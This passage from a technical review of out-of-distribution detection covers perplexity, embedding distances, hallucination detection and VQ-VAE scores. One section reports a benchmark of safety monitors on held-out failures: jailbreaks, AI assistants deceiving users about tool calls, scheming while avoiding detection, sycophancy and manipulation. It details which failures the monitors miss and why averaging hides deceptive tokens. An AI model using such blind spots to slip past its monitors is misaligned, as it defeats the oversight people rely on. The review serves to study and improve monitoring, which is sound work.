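In the ordinary version, z is the plain average of the token vectors. AP-OOD computes a separate weighted average for each direction wⱼ. A token with vector zₛ gets a weight proportional to exp(β wⱼ · zₛ). A larger β concentrates the weight on the tokens that point most strongly in that direction, and a β of zero gives the plain average. The method computes the reference point μ with the same kind of weighting over all the training tokens. It learns the directions by making the distances of familiar texts small, with a penalty that stops it from shrinking every direction to zero.

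Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two-token texts. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them, even though their tokens lie near different points.

On the BBC summariser, AP-OOD detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the input Mahalanobis distance. The method doesn't train on unfamiliar texts in this setting, but the researchers used general web text to choose β and the number of directions. A user with only familiar data would have to choose these values some other way.

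### Why the two studies rank the scores differently

Distances detect unfamiliar domains better than perplexity for the BBC summariser, but usually worse for Pythia. This is probably mainly because the two kinds of perplexity measure different things. Pythia scores the input itself, which is the kind of sequence it was trained to predict, so an unusual phrase anywhere in the input raises its loss. The summariser's perplexity covers only the sentence it writes, so a strange article affects it only if the article lowers the probability the model assigns to its wording.

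The breadth of the training data may also matter. BBC articles resemble one another, so a single Gaussian can describe their embeddings reasonably well, but the Pile mixes very different kinds of text. Suppose half of its embeddings lie near −1 on some axis and the other half near +1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is about 1, so a familiar text has a distance of about 1. An unfamiliar text at 0 has a distance of 0, so it looks more typical than any of the familiar texts. This could explain the reversed ranking of 4chan posts.

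But the nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume a single Gaussian, and it ranks 4chan posts almost as badly. It uses the same averaged embeddings, so averaging is a more likely cause. An experiment on the summariser supports this, since setting β to zero lowered AP-OOD's average AUROC on the input from 0.990 to 0.841. Hofmann and colleagues don't explain the Pythia ranking, and they tested only one small model, so the ranking could differ for larger ones.

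### Changes of style and changes of meaning

A text can be unfamiliar in style or in subject. Perplexity tends to be more sensitive to style, because it averages over all tokens and a change of style can affect most of them. Suppose a 20-token request has an average surprisal of 3 bits per token. Replacing one word with another from an unfamiliar subject might add 6 bits, which raises the average to 3.3. Misspelling five words, if each adds 6 bits, would raise it to 4.5.

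Some of the results for fine-tuned Llama models fit this pattern. Plain likelihood was much better at detecting spam text messages, which contain deliberate misspellings, than at detecting the unfamiliar requests in CLINC150, which differ from the familiar ones mainly in what the user wants.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) relied on this sensitivity in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, where they used perplexity to measure how far a statement is from a model's training data. They changed the form of true and false statements while trying to preserve the meaning, by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then used perplexity to compare all these changes on the same scale.

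They checked the scale on OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. For each statement, they counted how often its six-token sequences occurred in that data. These counts were highly correlated with perplexity, and their main conclusions also held when they used the counts instead. This is direct evidence that, for short factual statements and altered versions of them, perplexity reflects how much similar wording the model has seen.

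Such counts measure only wording, though. A false statement may consist entirely of common phrases, and a sound statement on a new subject may contain phrases nobody has written before. Despite the correlation, low perplexity also doesn't always mean familiar text, since a passage can become predictable by repeating itself.

Embedding distances can respond to meaning even when the wording is ordinary, because the network has already combined each word with its context. They can also respond to style, since the summariser's distances separated BBC articles from those of other publishers, although both report much the same kinds of events. Perplexity can detect a new subject if it brings enough new vocabulary, which may be why Pythia's perplexity did well on articles about long COVID. But perplexity missed annual reports, which are long documents in conventional business English.

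### Repetition, length and tokenisers

Repeating a text makes it more predictable. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average loss of 4 bits per token when it first appears. If the model detects the repetition, each further copy might average only 0.2 bits per token. Ten copies in a row then average 0.58 bits per token, and the perplexity falls from 16 to 1.5, even though the repeated text is unlike ordinary prose. Repeated motifs inflate likelihoods in protein models in a similar way. In a document, standard clauses or a pasted page header could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

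A text's length affects its average loss per token. The first words are hard to predict because they have little or no context. If the first 20 tokens have a loss of 6 bits each and all later ones have a loss of 3, a message of 40 tokens averages 4.5 bits and an article of 1,000 tokens averages 3.06. A threshold set on articles would flag ordinary messages. Comparing only texts of similar length, or scoring the same number of tokens from each, removes most of this difference.

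The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Discrete Diffusion Models*. This makes perplexities from different models hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,200 characters into 300 tokens at 3 bits each, and another splits it into 240 tokens at 3.5 bits each. The first has the lower perplexity, 8 against 11.3, but it uses 900 bits for the whole text while the second uses only 840. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters gives 0.75 and 0.70 bits per character, which ranks the models correctly.

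Normalizing by character count makes models' scores comparable on the same text, but not across languages, because languages differ in how much they express per character. A threshold chosen for one model and language needs rechecking before use with another.

### Machine-written text

Text from language models is a common kind of input not written by humans, and it tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared human answers to questions with answers from ChatGPT and from Mistral-7B, an open model. The researchers scored the texts with older models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. Machine-written answers are usually longer, so they first matched each human answer with a machine-written one within 20% of its word count.

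Low perplexity identified the machine-written answers with an AUROC of about 0.91. A detector that instead flagged high perplexity, with human writing as the familiar class, would have an AUROC of about 0.09. This reversal is nearly as complete as the one for images of house numbers under models trained on CIFAR-10.

At least part of this comes from sampling settings that suppress unlikely words, a filter human writers don't have. For the Mistral answers, Baidya and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and sampled only from the most probable tokens that together reached a probability of 0.9. Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model samples directly from these probabilities, the average surprisal (negative log probability) of the chosen token is 1.30 bits. The two settings remove the third option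 and change the probabilities of the others to about 0.73 and 0.27, so the average surprisal under the original probabilities falls to 1.01 bits.

A two-sided threshold, as in the typicality test, would catch some of this text, but it would also flag human writing that is plain or follows a template. Baidya and colleagues found that the variation in perplexity from one sentence to the next was more informative. In a classifier that combined more than 60 features of style and wording, this variation was among the most useful for telling human and machine-written answers apart.

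## Does high perplexity mark wrong or unsafe output?

High perplexity is a weak sign that output is wrong or unsafe, because a false or harmful reply can use ordinary wording. In recent tests, perplexity was usually better than chance at identifying wrong answers, though sometimes only barely. It raised the recall of a safety classifier by a few percentage points, but missed almost all instances of some kinds of unsafe behaviour.

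### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

A text can be unfamiliar to a model, false, or unsafe without having either of the other two properties. A harmless joke in Swahili is unfamiliar to a model trained on English conversations, but it isn't false. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false, but it is a common mistake in common words, and it harms nobody. A guide to breaking into a parked car is unsafe, but it can be accurate and use the ordinary wording of a repair manual.

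Models make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, as they did on the exam questions with typing errors, so high perplexity can be an indirect sign of error. Its reliability has to be measured separately for each use.

### Choosing the more accurate model

Researchers often compare models by the perplexity each assigns to the correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the model with the lower perplexity may be less accurate.

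Their first argument concerns a task in which a model must copy a string of bits exactly. It relies on a theorem that Pasten and colleagues proved in 2025 for transformers with most of the usual position encodings. If two long prompts end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model predicts almost the same thing after both. So if the model confidently copies one very long string, flipping a single bit in the prompt hardly changes its predictions, and it writes out the original string with the flipped bit wrong.

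This mistake barely raises the perplexity when the string is long. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct value of every bit except one, and 0.01 to the correct value of the bit it flips. The loss is 0.0145 bits on each of the others and 6.64 on the flipped one. The average loss on the correct copy is then 0.68 bits for a string of 10 but only 0.021 for a string of 1,000, although the model's own copy is wrong in both cases.

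Veličković and colleagues used a small transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, to compare a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The trend was noisier for Gemma, which sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

Their second argument doesn't depend on averaging over a long sequence. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model always gives the answer it chooses the same probability c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its average loss on the correct answers is

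−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to four imaginary models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence c | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.80 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0.72 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| D | 95% | 99.9% | 0.50 |

Model B has a lower loss than A only because A assigns too little probability to its own predictions. C has a lower loss than D because D assigns so much probability to its predictions that each of its few errors adds about 10 bits. Anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model in both pairs.

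Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether each contained an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, log-perplexity and the F1 score, a standard measure of classification quality, had a correlation of −0.94 across the checkpoints, so lower perplexity reliably went with better predictions. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the best accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities, and its predictions were among the most confident.

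Perplexity therefore became misleading just when the inputs were OOD. But this result comes from one small model on a task chosen because it is hard for transformers, and the experiment compares whole models rather than testing whether perplexity can pick out individual wrong answers.

### Detecting a model's own wrong answers

The perplexity of a model's reply can be computed even when there is no correct answer to compare it with. In the tests below, AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones, rather than OOD inputs from familiar ones. Researchers usually call the wrong answers hallucinations.

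*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) compares perplexity with two scores borrowed from OOD detection for image classifiers. It treats each generation step as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. The model turns the text so far into a vector, and the token whose weights best match that vector gets the highest probability. One of the scores, fDBD, estimates how far the vector would have to move for another token to rank first. A short distance means that another token nearly ranked first. fDBD divides this distance by the vector's distance from the average training vector, then averages the result over the most likely alternatives and over all steps.

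People outside the developer usually can't compute that average, because the training data is private or too large. Liu and colleagues instead use the point at which all tokens are as close to equally likely as possible. For the other borrowed score, which measures how closely the vector aligns with the top token's weights, this substitute worked better than an average estimated from sample questions (0.661 against 0.628).

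Each cell gives the AUROC for perplexity, then for fDBD:

| Model | Commonsense questions | School mathematics | Multiple-choice algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 / 0.692 | 0.696 / 0.764 | 0.729 / 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.619 / 0.725 | 0.715 / 0.772 | 0.717 / 0.782 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.584 / 0.657 | 0.769 / 0.806 | 0.539 / 0.654 |

Perplexity does slightly better than chance throughout. Its best and worst results both come from the largest model. The distance score is consistently better than perplexity and takes hardly any extra time, but Liu and colleagues warn that its advantage can shrink when answers are a few tokens long.

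How well perplexity detects wrong answers varies widely by task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using another language model to judge which answers were wrong. Across task types and four main models, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.513 for science problems to 0.832 for requests that require calling a software tool, both with Llama models.

Every result in that comparison is at least 0.5, even for the weakest detectors. Liu and colleagues note that papers in this field conventionally report AUROCs only between 0.5 and 1, so the figures may hide reversed rankings. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), however, reports AUROCs between 0.411 and 0.497 for three simple confidence scores, including average token probability, on two older 7-billion-parameter models.

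One reason for such weak results is that models can be confidently wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt, without trying to trick the model, until it gave a wrong answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the setting. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found wrong answers with high probability, as well as correct answers with low certainty, so no threshold on certainty can cleanly separate correct answers from wrong ones.

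Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing when a model is uncertain. High perplexity can indicate that a model guessed, but it doesn't show whether the guess is wrong. For example, if a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives every date the same probability, its answer has the same perplexity whether it is right or wrong.

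### A benchmark of unfamiliar safety failures

Companies often monitor safety with a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The guard model may miss kinds of unsafe behaviour that weren't in its training data, and an OOD detector might catch some of them because they look unusual.

This is hard to test with existing guard models, because their developers have trained them on large collections of known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out certain failures. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has seven test sets of the failures they left out.

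Four of the seven sets have unusual prompts. In jailbreaks, the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it. In two sets, the assistant deceives the user about tools, either by claiming that a failed or nonexistent tool worked or by secretly making a tool call the user didn't ask for. In the fourth, the assistant writes insecure code. The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual replies, in which the assistant plans to harm the user while avoiding detection (scheming), flatters the user extremely (sycophancy), or subtly pushes the user into harmful actions (controlling).

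Feng and colleagues used another language model to check that these failures were absent from the training data. It found matches in at most 8% of a sample for any failure, and usually in under 1%. They attribute most of these matches to the checker's mistakes.

For the perplexity score, they fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations, including the user's messages, and computed the mean perplexity per token of each test conversation. They also measured the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal vector at the last token and its vectors for safe training conversations. They multiplied each OOD score by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the held-out failures.

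The threshold in every case flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
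| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

These averages include the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. On the seven held-out failures alone, the guard model averages 31.3% by itself, 36.3% with perplexity, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both. Perplexity helps most with jailbreaks and is better than Mahalanobis distance for sycophancy. Neither score makes the monitor useful against insecure code or deception about tools.

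Letting the guard model alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1% raises its average recall to 44.1%, a slightly larger gain than adding perplexity gives at 1%. Across the six models that Feng and colleagues tried, adding perplexity raised average recall by between 0.2 and 5.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was for Gemma 2 27B, which they suspect they trained with unsuitable settings.

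They also tried an ensemble of five guard models, flagging a conversation if any one of them gave it a high enough score. Its average recall was 37.1%, lower than a single guard model's, because the five produced very similar scores.

Training on related failures improved detection of tool deception far more than either OOD score did. When Feng and colleagues trained the guard model on the other six held-out sets as well, its recall rose to 31% for false claims about tools and 41% for hidden tool calls. Much of this gain probably comes from the similarity between those two sets. Recall reached only 2% for insecure code, which resembles none of the other sets.

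### When a few surprising tokens disappear in the average

In one of the false-claim examples, the user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready. The announcement uses the same words as a truthful one. A model with the error message in its context may assign a low probability to the first cheerful word, but the rest of the sentence is predictable after that word.

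Suppose safe conversations average 2 bits per token, and only 1% of them exceed 2.7. If four tokens in a conversation of 400 cost 12 bits each and the rest cost 2, the average is

(396 × 2 + 4 × 12) / 400 = 2.1 bits

This is far below the threshold. Now suppose a flattering reply makes 150 of the 400 tokens mildly surprising, at 4 bits each. The average is then 2.75 bits, and the detector flags the conversation, although no token is as surprising as the four in the first case. Feng and colleagues saw this difference when they mapped perplexity token by token. Many words stood out in a sycophantic reply, but very few did in a conversation with a false claim about a tool.

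Adding perplexity reduced recall for both kinds of tool deception, which dilution doesn't explain. One possible reason is that tool descriptions and tool calls follow a rigid, repetitive format. If that makes these conversations more predictable than ordinary safe ones, adding perplexity moves them further from the threshold.

Scoring short windows of text and keeping the highest score reduces dilution, but with a fixed threshold it causes more false alarms as conversations get longer. A 20-token window that contains the four surprising tokens averages 4 bits instead of 2.1. Ordinary conversations also contain surprising stretches, such as names, numbers and changes of subject. Suppose any 20-token window of a safe conversation has a 1% chance of averaging more than 4 bits. A 400-token conversation has 20 separate windows, so if the windows are independent, about 18% of safe conversations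 of that length would exceed 4 bits somewhere. At 2,000 tokens, about 63% would. Keeping false alarms at 1% for 400 tokens would require a threshold that only about one safe window in 2,000 exceeds, and longer conversations would need a higher threshold.

At the extreme, a text could be scored by its single most surprising token, but then one rare surname could trigger an alarm. A compromise is to add up only the losses above a cut-off, as in the work on medical images described earlier. Veličković and colleagues point to LongPPL, a variant of perplexity that counts only some of the tokens in a long text, as another way to keep averaging from hiding the surprising ones. Feng and colleagues used only the plain average for perplexity, so we don't know whether any of these methods would detect tool deception. They can help only if the deceptive tokens are surprising to the model, and people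 can also deliberately write inputs that have low perplexity.

### False alarms on harmless text

A detector of unfamiliar text also flags text that is unfamiliar but harmless. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The thresholds were the same as before, so each monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations in English:

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
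|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor has slightly higher average recall than with perplexity, but it flags nearly everything in Swahili. The effect on total false alarms depends on how common Swahili text is. If 200 of 10,000 harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor would flag about 120 of the 10,000 with perplexity and about 295 with Mahalanobis distance, almost three times the 100 expected from the 1% threshold.

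Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal distances removed most of these false alarms, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. But someone first has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless, and the fix has to be repeated for other kinds of harmless text that the detector flags as unfamiliar. After this change, an unsafe conversation in Swahili also no longer stands out for its language, so the monitor has to detect the harmful content.

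## What do reconstruction and quantisation error measure that likelihood does not?

A language model's tokens usually encode a text exactly, so their likelihood covers the whole input. Turning scans, recordings or sensor traces into a short sequence of tokens discards detail, which the likelihood does not cover. Reconstruction error and quantisation error measure how badly an input fits this conversion, while the autoregressive loss measures how unusual the resulting token sequence is. An input can look normal on one of these scores and strange on another.

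### From a signal to tokens and back

In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, which processes an input in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input into a grid or sequence of vectors, each summarising one region.
2. The model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The entry's number in the list is the token.
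3. A decoder network turns the chosen entries into a copy of the input.

"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" uses a grid of 32 by 32 tokens and a codebook of 512 entries to encode colour photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Each token takes 9 bits, so a photograph shrinks from 393,216 bits to 9,216. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

The training loss has three parts. One lowers the reconstruction error, another moves each codebook entry towards its best position, which is the average of the vectors assigned to it, and the third keeps the encoder's vectors close to their entries. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient from the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output.

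A separate autoregressive model then learns which token sequences are common. *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer for this step. The encoder reduces a head scan with 6.4 million values to 1,573 tokens from a codebook of 256 entries, and the transformer reads the three-dimensional grid of tokens as one sequence. *Masked-Token Prediction for Anomaly Detection at the Large Hadron Collider* (2026) uses a similar design. It trains the VQ-VAE only on ordinary background events, freezes it, and trains a second model to predict hidden tokens.

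### The three formulas

Let x be an input with N values and x̂ the decoder's copy. The encoder produces T vectors vₜ, whose nearest codebook entries are eₜ and whose tokens are zₜ. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* defines the scores for welding signals in this way:

reconstruction error = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

quantisation error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖vₜ − eₜ‖²

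autoregressive loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Quantisation error needs only the encoder and codebook. Reconstruction error also needs the decoder, and the autoregressive loss needs the transformer instead.

*Self-Supervised Speech Quality Estimation and Enhancement Using Only Clean Speech* (2024) compares vectors with codebook entries by cosine similarity rather than squared distance. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a vector twice as long as its entry but pointing the same way has perfect similarity, although the squared distance may be large. Its quantisation score matched listeners' judgements of speech quality much better than reconstruction error did. The paper's explanation is that codebook entries learned from clean speech represent high-level units such as phonemes.

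### One bound, two parts

Under the complete model, an input's probability is a sum over all the token sequences z′ that the decoder could turn into it:

p(x) = Σ p(x | z′) p(z′)

No term is negative, so keeping only the term for the input's own sequence z gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ log p(x | z) + log p(z)

The second part is −T times the autoregressive loss. The first depends on how close the decoder's copy is. If the decoder predicts each value with a Gaussian of fixed variance σ², the bound becomes, in natural logarithms,

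−log p(x) ≤ N × reconstruction error / (2σ²) + T × autoregressive loss + constant

Van den Oord and colleagues argue that the bound is nearly exact in a fully trained model, because the decoder should give an input almost no probability under any token sequence except the one the encoder produces. That argument concerns inputs like those in training. The encoder might map an unfamiliar input to a poor sequence, which would leave the bound loose.

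During training, the VQ-VAE treats all tokens as equally probable. Each token in a head scan then takes 8 bits, or about 12,600 bits per scan, and only the reconstruction part differs between scans. The transformer makes the token part informative, but a score that uses only this part leaves out reconstruction error. *Unsupervised brain imaging 3D anomaly detection and segmentation with transformers* leaves it out by setting the image's log-likelihood equal to that of its tokens. Suppose one image takes 500 units for its tokens and 100 for reconstruction, while another takes 480 and 300. The second looks more normal by its tokens alone, but its total is higher, at 780 against 600.

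Adding the reconstruction and token parts doesn't necessarily give a better detector. The reconstruction part of a head scan sums 6.4 million squared errors, so the choice of σ² largely determines how much the 1,573 tokens affect the total. The combined score also approximates the likelihood of the whole input, which can favour simple inputs.

Quantisation error doesn't appear in the bound. Training keeps it small so that the encoder and codebook stay matched, but the decoder receives only the chosen entry, not its distance from the original vector.

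### A codebook with two entries

Suppose the codebook contains only 0 and 1, and the encoder and decoder leave values unchanged. Quantisation error and reconstruction error are then the same. The training signals alternate between values near 0 and values near 1. After seeing them, the autoregressive model gives each possible first token a probability of 0.5, and from then on gives 0.98 to a switch and 0.02 to a repeat. Four signals score as follows:

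| Signal | Tokens | Quantisation error | Autoregressive loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 (familiar) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 3.08 |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.2025 | 0.27 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (blank) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.48 |

The signal 0, 0, 1, 1 lies exactly on the codebook entries, so its quantisation error is zero, lower than the familiar signal's. But its order is wrong, and each of its two repeats has a surprisal of 5.64 bits. The third signal has nearly the largest quantisation error possible for values between 0 and 1, but its tokens are the same as the familiar signal's.

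The blank signal has a high autoregressive loss only because repeats were rare in training. If the training signals had repeated the previous token 90% of the time, the blank signal's loss would be 0.36 bits per token, compared with an average of 0.60 for familiar signals. No signal could then have a lower loss than the blank one, just as no sequence from the biased coin is more likely than all heads. The blank signal's quantisation error is zero whether repeats are rare or common in training.

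Real encoders change their input, so reconstruction error and quantisation error can differ. Suppose the encoder averages each pair of values and the decoder writes the chosen codebook entry twice. The pair −0.5, 0.5 averages to 0. If 0 is a codebook entry, the quantisation error is zero, but the decoder outputs 0, 0, so the mean squared reconstruction error is 0.25. Only reconstruction error measures the detail that the encoder discarded. *Weakly supervised marine animal detection from remote sensing images* (2023) describes a method that uses both kinds of evidence, merging a map of reconstruction differences with a map computed from the encoded vectors.

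### Different inputs, same tokens

Two inputs with the same tokens have the same autoregressive loss, however good the transformer is. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Local-Sensitive VQVAE and Global-Sensitive Transformers* (2023) describes replacing vectors with codebook entries as irreversible. A head scan's tokens hold about 12,600 bits, far too few to distinguish all possible arrangements of its 6.4 million values, so many different scans must have the same tokens.

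This may be why Graham and colleagues could not detect mild noise in head scans from the token likelihood. The AUROC was 0.49 at the two lower noise levels they tried. They didn't report whether the noise changed any tokens.

Near the boundary between two codebook entries, a small change in the input can change the likelihood without changing the quantisation error. In the toy example, changing the first value of 0.49, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 to 0.51 changes the first token from 0 to 1. The autoregressive loss rises from 0.27 to 1.68 bits, while the quantisation error stays the same.

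### Decoders that copy unfamiliar inputs

Reconstruction error can detect an unfamiliar input only if the model reconstructs it badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that a model can reconstruct an input well even when it is very far from the training data. A linear autoencoder learns the flat surface that best fits its training data and projects every input onto it, so it perfectly reconstructs any input already on that surface. If all the training points are pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 1, the autoencoder also perfectly reconstructs the pair (1000, 1000).

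Many non-linear networks behave similarly outside the training data. Their units switch on or off as the input changes, but beyond some point they stop switching, and the network becomes linear.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, using just two numbers to encode each image. By searching the possible codes, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Such failures did not occur with every choice of digits or random initialisation, and some disappeared and returned during training. A user who has only in-distribution data can't tell whether a particular autoencoder has this problem.

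The linear proof doesn't carry over directly to a VQ-VAE because the decoder receives only codebook entries. But the decoder can still combine familiar entries in unfamiliar ways, as it did for 0, 0, 1, 1. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* reports that a VQ-VAE with enough tokens copies abnormal regions of medical images. Those regions did produce improbable tokens, so the paper bases its whole-image score on those tokens instead of reconstruction error.

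The welding study likewise attributes the weaker performance of its reconstruction score to how well the VQ-VAE reconstructs signals from a new type of joint. The study's quality classifier performed less well on the new joint, so low reconstruction error doesn't mean that other parts of the system will work. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality for the same reason.

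### Codebook entries where data is rare

Quantisation error is a useful score if the codebook covers only normal data. *VQ-VAD* (2026), a method for finding abnormal human movement in video, assumes this of a codebook trained on normal motion, but uses reconstruction error as its score.

The theory of quantisation gives a reason for doubt. *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) restates a classic result for large codebooks that minimise the squared error. If the data has density f in d dimensions, the density of entries should be proportional to

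f^(d/(d+2))

In one dimension the exponent is 1/3, so a region where data is 1,000 times rarer has only 10 times fewer entries per unit of length. Those entries are 10 times further apart, so the typical squared error there is 100 times larger, which still clearly identifies the region as rare.

In more dimensions, the error differs less between dense and sparse regions, because the distance between neighbouring codebook entries changes much less than their number. The typical squared error is proportional to f^(−2/(d+2)), where f is the density and d is the number of dimensions. For the same thousandfold difference in density, the error in the sparser region is only about 3.2 times larger in 10 dimensions, and 5.5% larger in 256. The codebook for head scans has 256 dimensions but also only 256 entries, and the encoded vectors may vary in far fewer directions, so these figures show the trend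 but don't predict that codebook's errors.

Training can also leave some entries unused, a problem known as codebook collapse. If an unfamiliar input's vector falls near an unused entry, its quantisation error is low, but the transformer would probably give that entry's token a low probability because it never occurred in training.

### How much compression to use

Compression determines how much of the input the transformer can take into account. A transformer with one token per pixel value is an ordinary pixel model and can rely on local detail. Graham and colleagues trained one transformer on the 784 pixels of Fashion-MNIST images and another on 49 VQ-VAE tokens per image. The pixel model gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than clothes, while the token model correctly gave clothes the higher likelihoods.

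They also varied the compression of head scans. The table gives AUROCs for token likelihood from *Transformer-based out-of-distribution detection for clinically safe segmentation*, using VQ-VAEs trained with squared reconstruction error:

| Unfamiliar scans | 12,584 tokens | 1,573 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Head MR | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Head CT, skull removed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Head CT, intensity reduced to 1% | 0.00 | 0.96 |
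| Head CT, moderate noise | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Head CT, strong noise | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Stronger compression corrected three complete reversals but made noise harder to detect, perhaps because it removed fine detail. Graham and colleagues suggest that the transformer had more trouble learning what was normal from the longer sequences that weaker compression produces. For the darkened scans, another possible cause is that smaller regions more often contain only empty background, whose tokens are common in training.

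The training loss also affects which details the tokens preserve, even when the number of tokens stays the same. With 1,573 tokens, adding a network trained to tell copies from real scans lowered the AUROC for the darkened scans from 0.96 to 0.00. The AUROC rose to 1.00 when training also compared scans and copies using another network's features.

Heavy compression also makes reconstruction error harder to interpret. When van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech to a sequence 64 times shorter than the recording, the reconstructed speech kept the words but changed the waveform and intonation. A sample-by-sample comparison would therefore give a large error even for familiar speech.

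## Which score does best when all are computed on the same data?

No score does best on every kind of data. For head scans, token likelihood works far better than the same autoencoder's reconstruction error, but the error left after a diffusion model denoises the scan works better still. For welding signals, autoregressive loss has the best published result, but its lead over the runner-up is tiny, and the metric used is a poor measure of OOD detection.

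### Two kinds of welded joint

*Metal Arc Welding* (2025), the open dataset behind the welding study, contains voltage and current readings taken 100,000 times a second. Each row covers one welding cycle, with 200 voltage readings and 200 current readings. Inspectors judge a weld's quality by cutting through the seam and examining the cross-section, so labels are expensive.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* uses welds on overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies partly on top of another, as in-distribution data. Its out-of-distribution data are welds on T-joints, where two sheets meet at a right angle and heat drains away differently. A latent transformer was trained on 48,758 overlap cycles to predict the next token and to classify welds as satisfactory or substandard. Another 4,676 overlap cycles were used for validation and 104,531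 T-joint cycles for testing.

The researchers rated each detector with a combined measure of their own:

(β × ID + ID − OOD) / (β × ID + ID)

ID and OOD are the classifier's F1 scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. The measure is high if the classifier does well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. With their choice of β = 0.5, it simplifies to

1 − OOD / (1.5 × ID)

If the classifier does equally well on both, the result is already 0.33. The table gives the published results for the latent transformer, averaged over five training runs. The last column follows from the formula:

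| Detection score | Combined measure (spread) | OOD F1 divided by ID F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive loss | 0.35 (0.08) | 0.98 |
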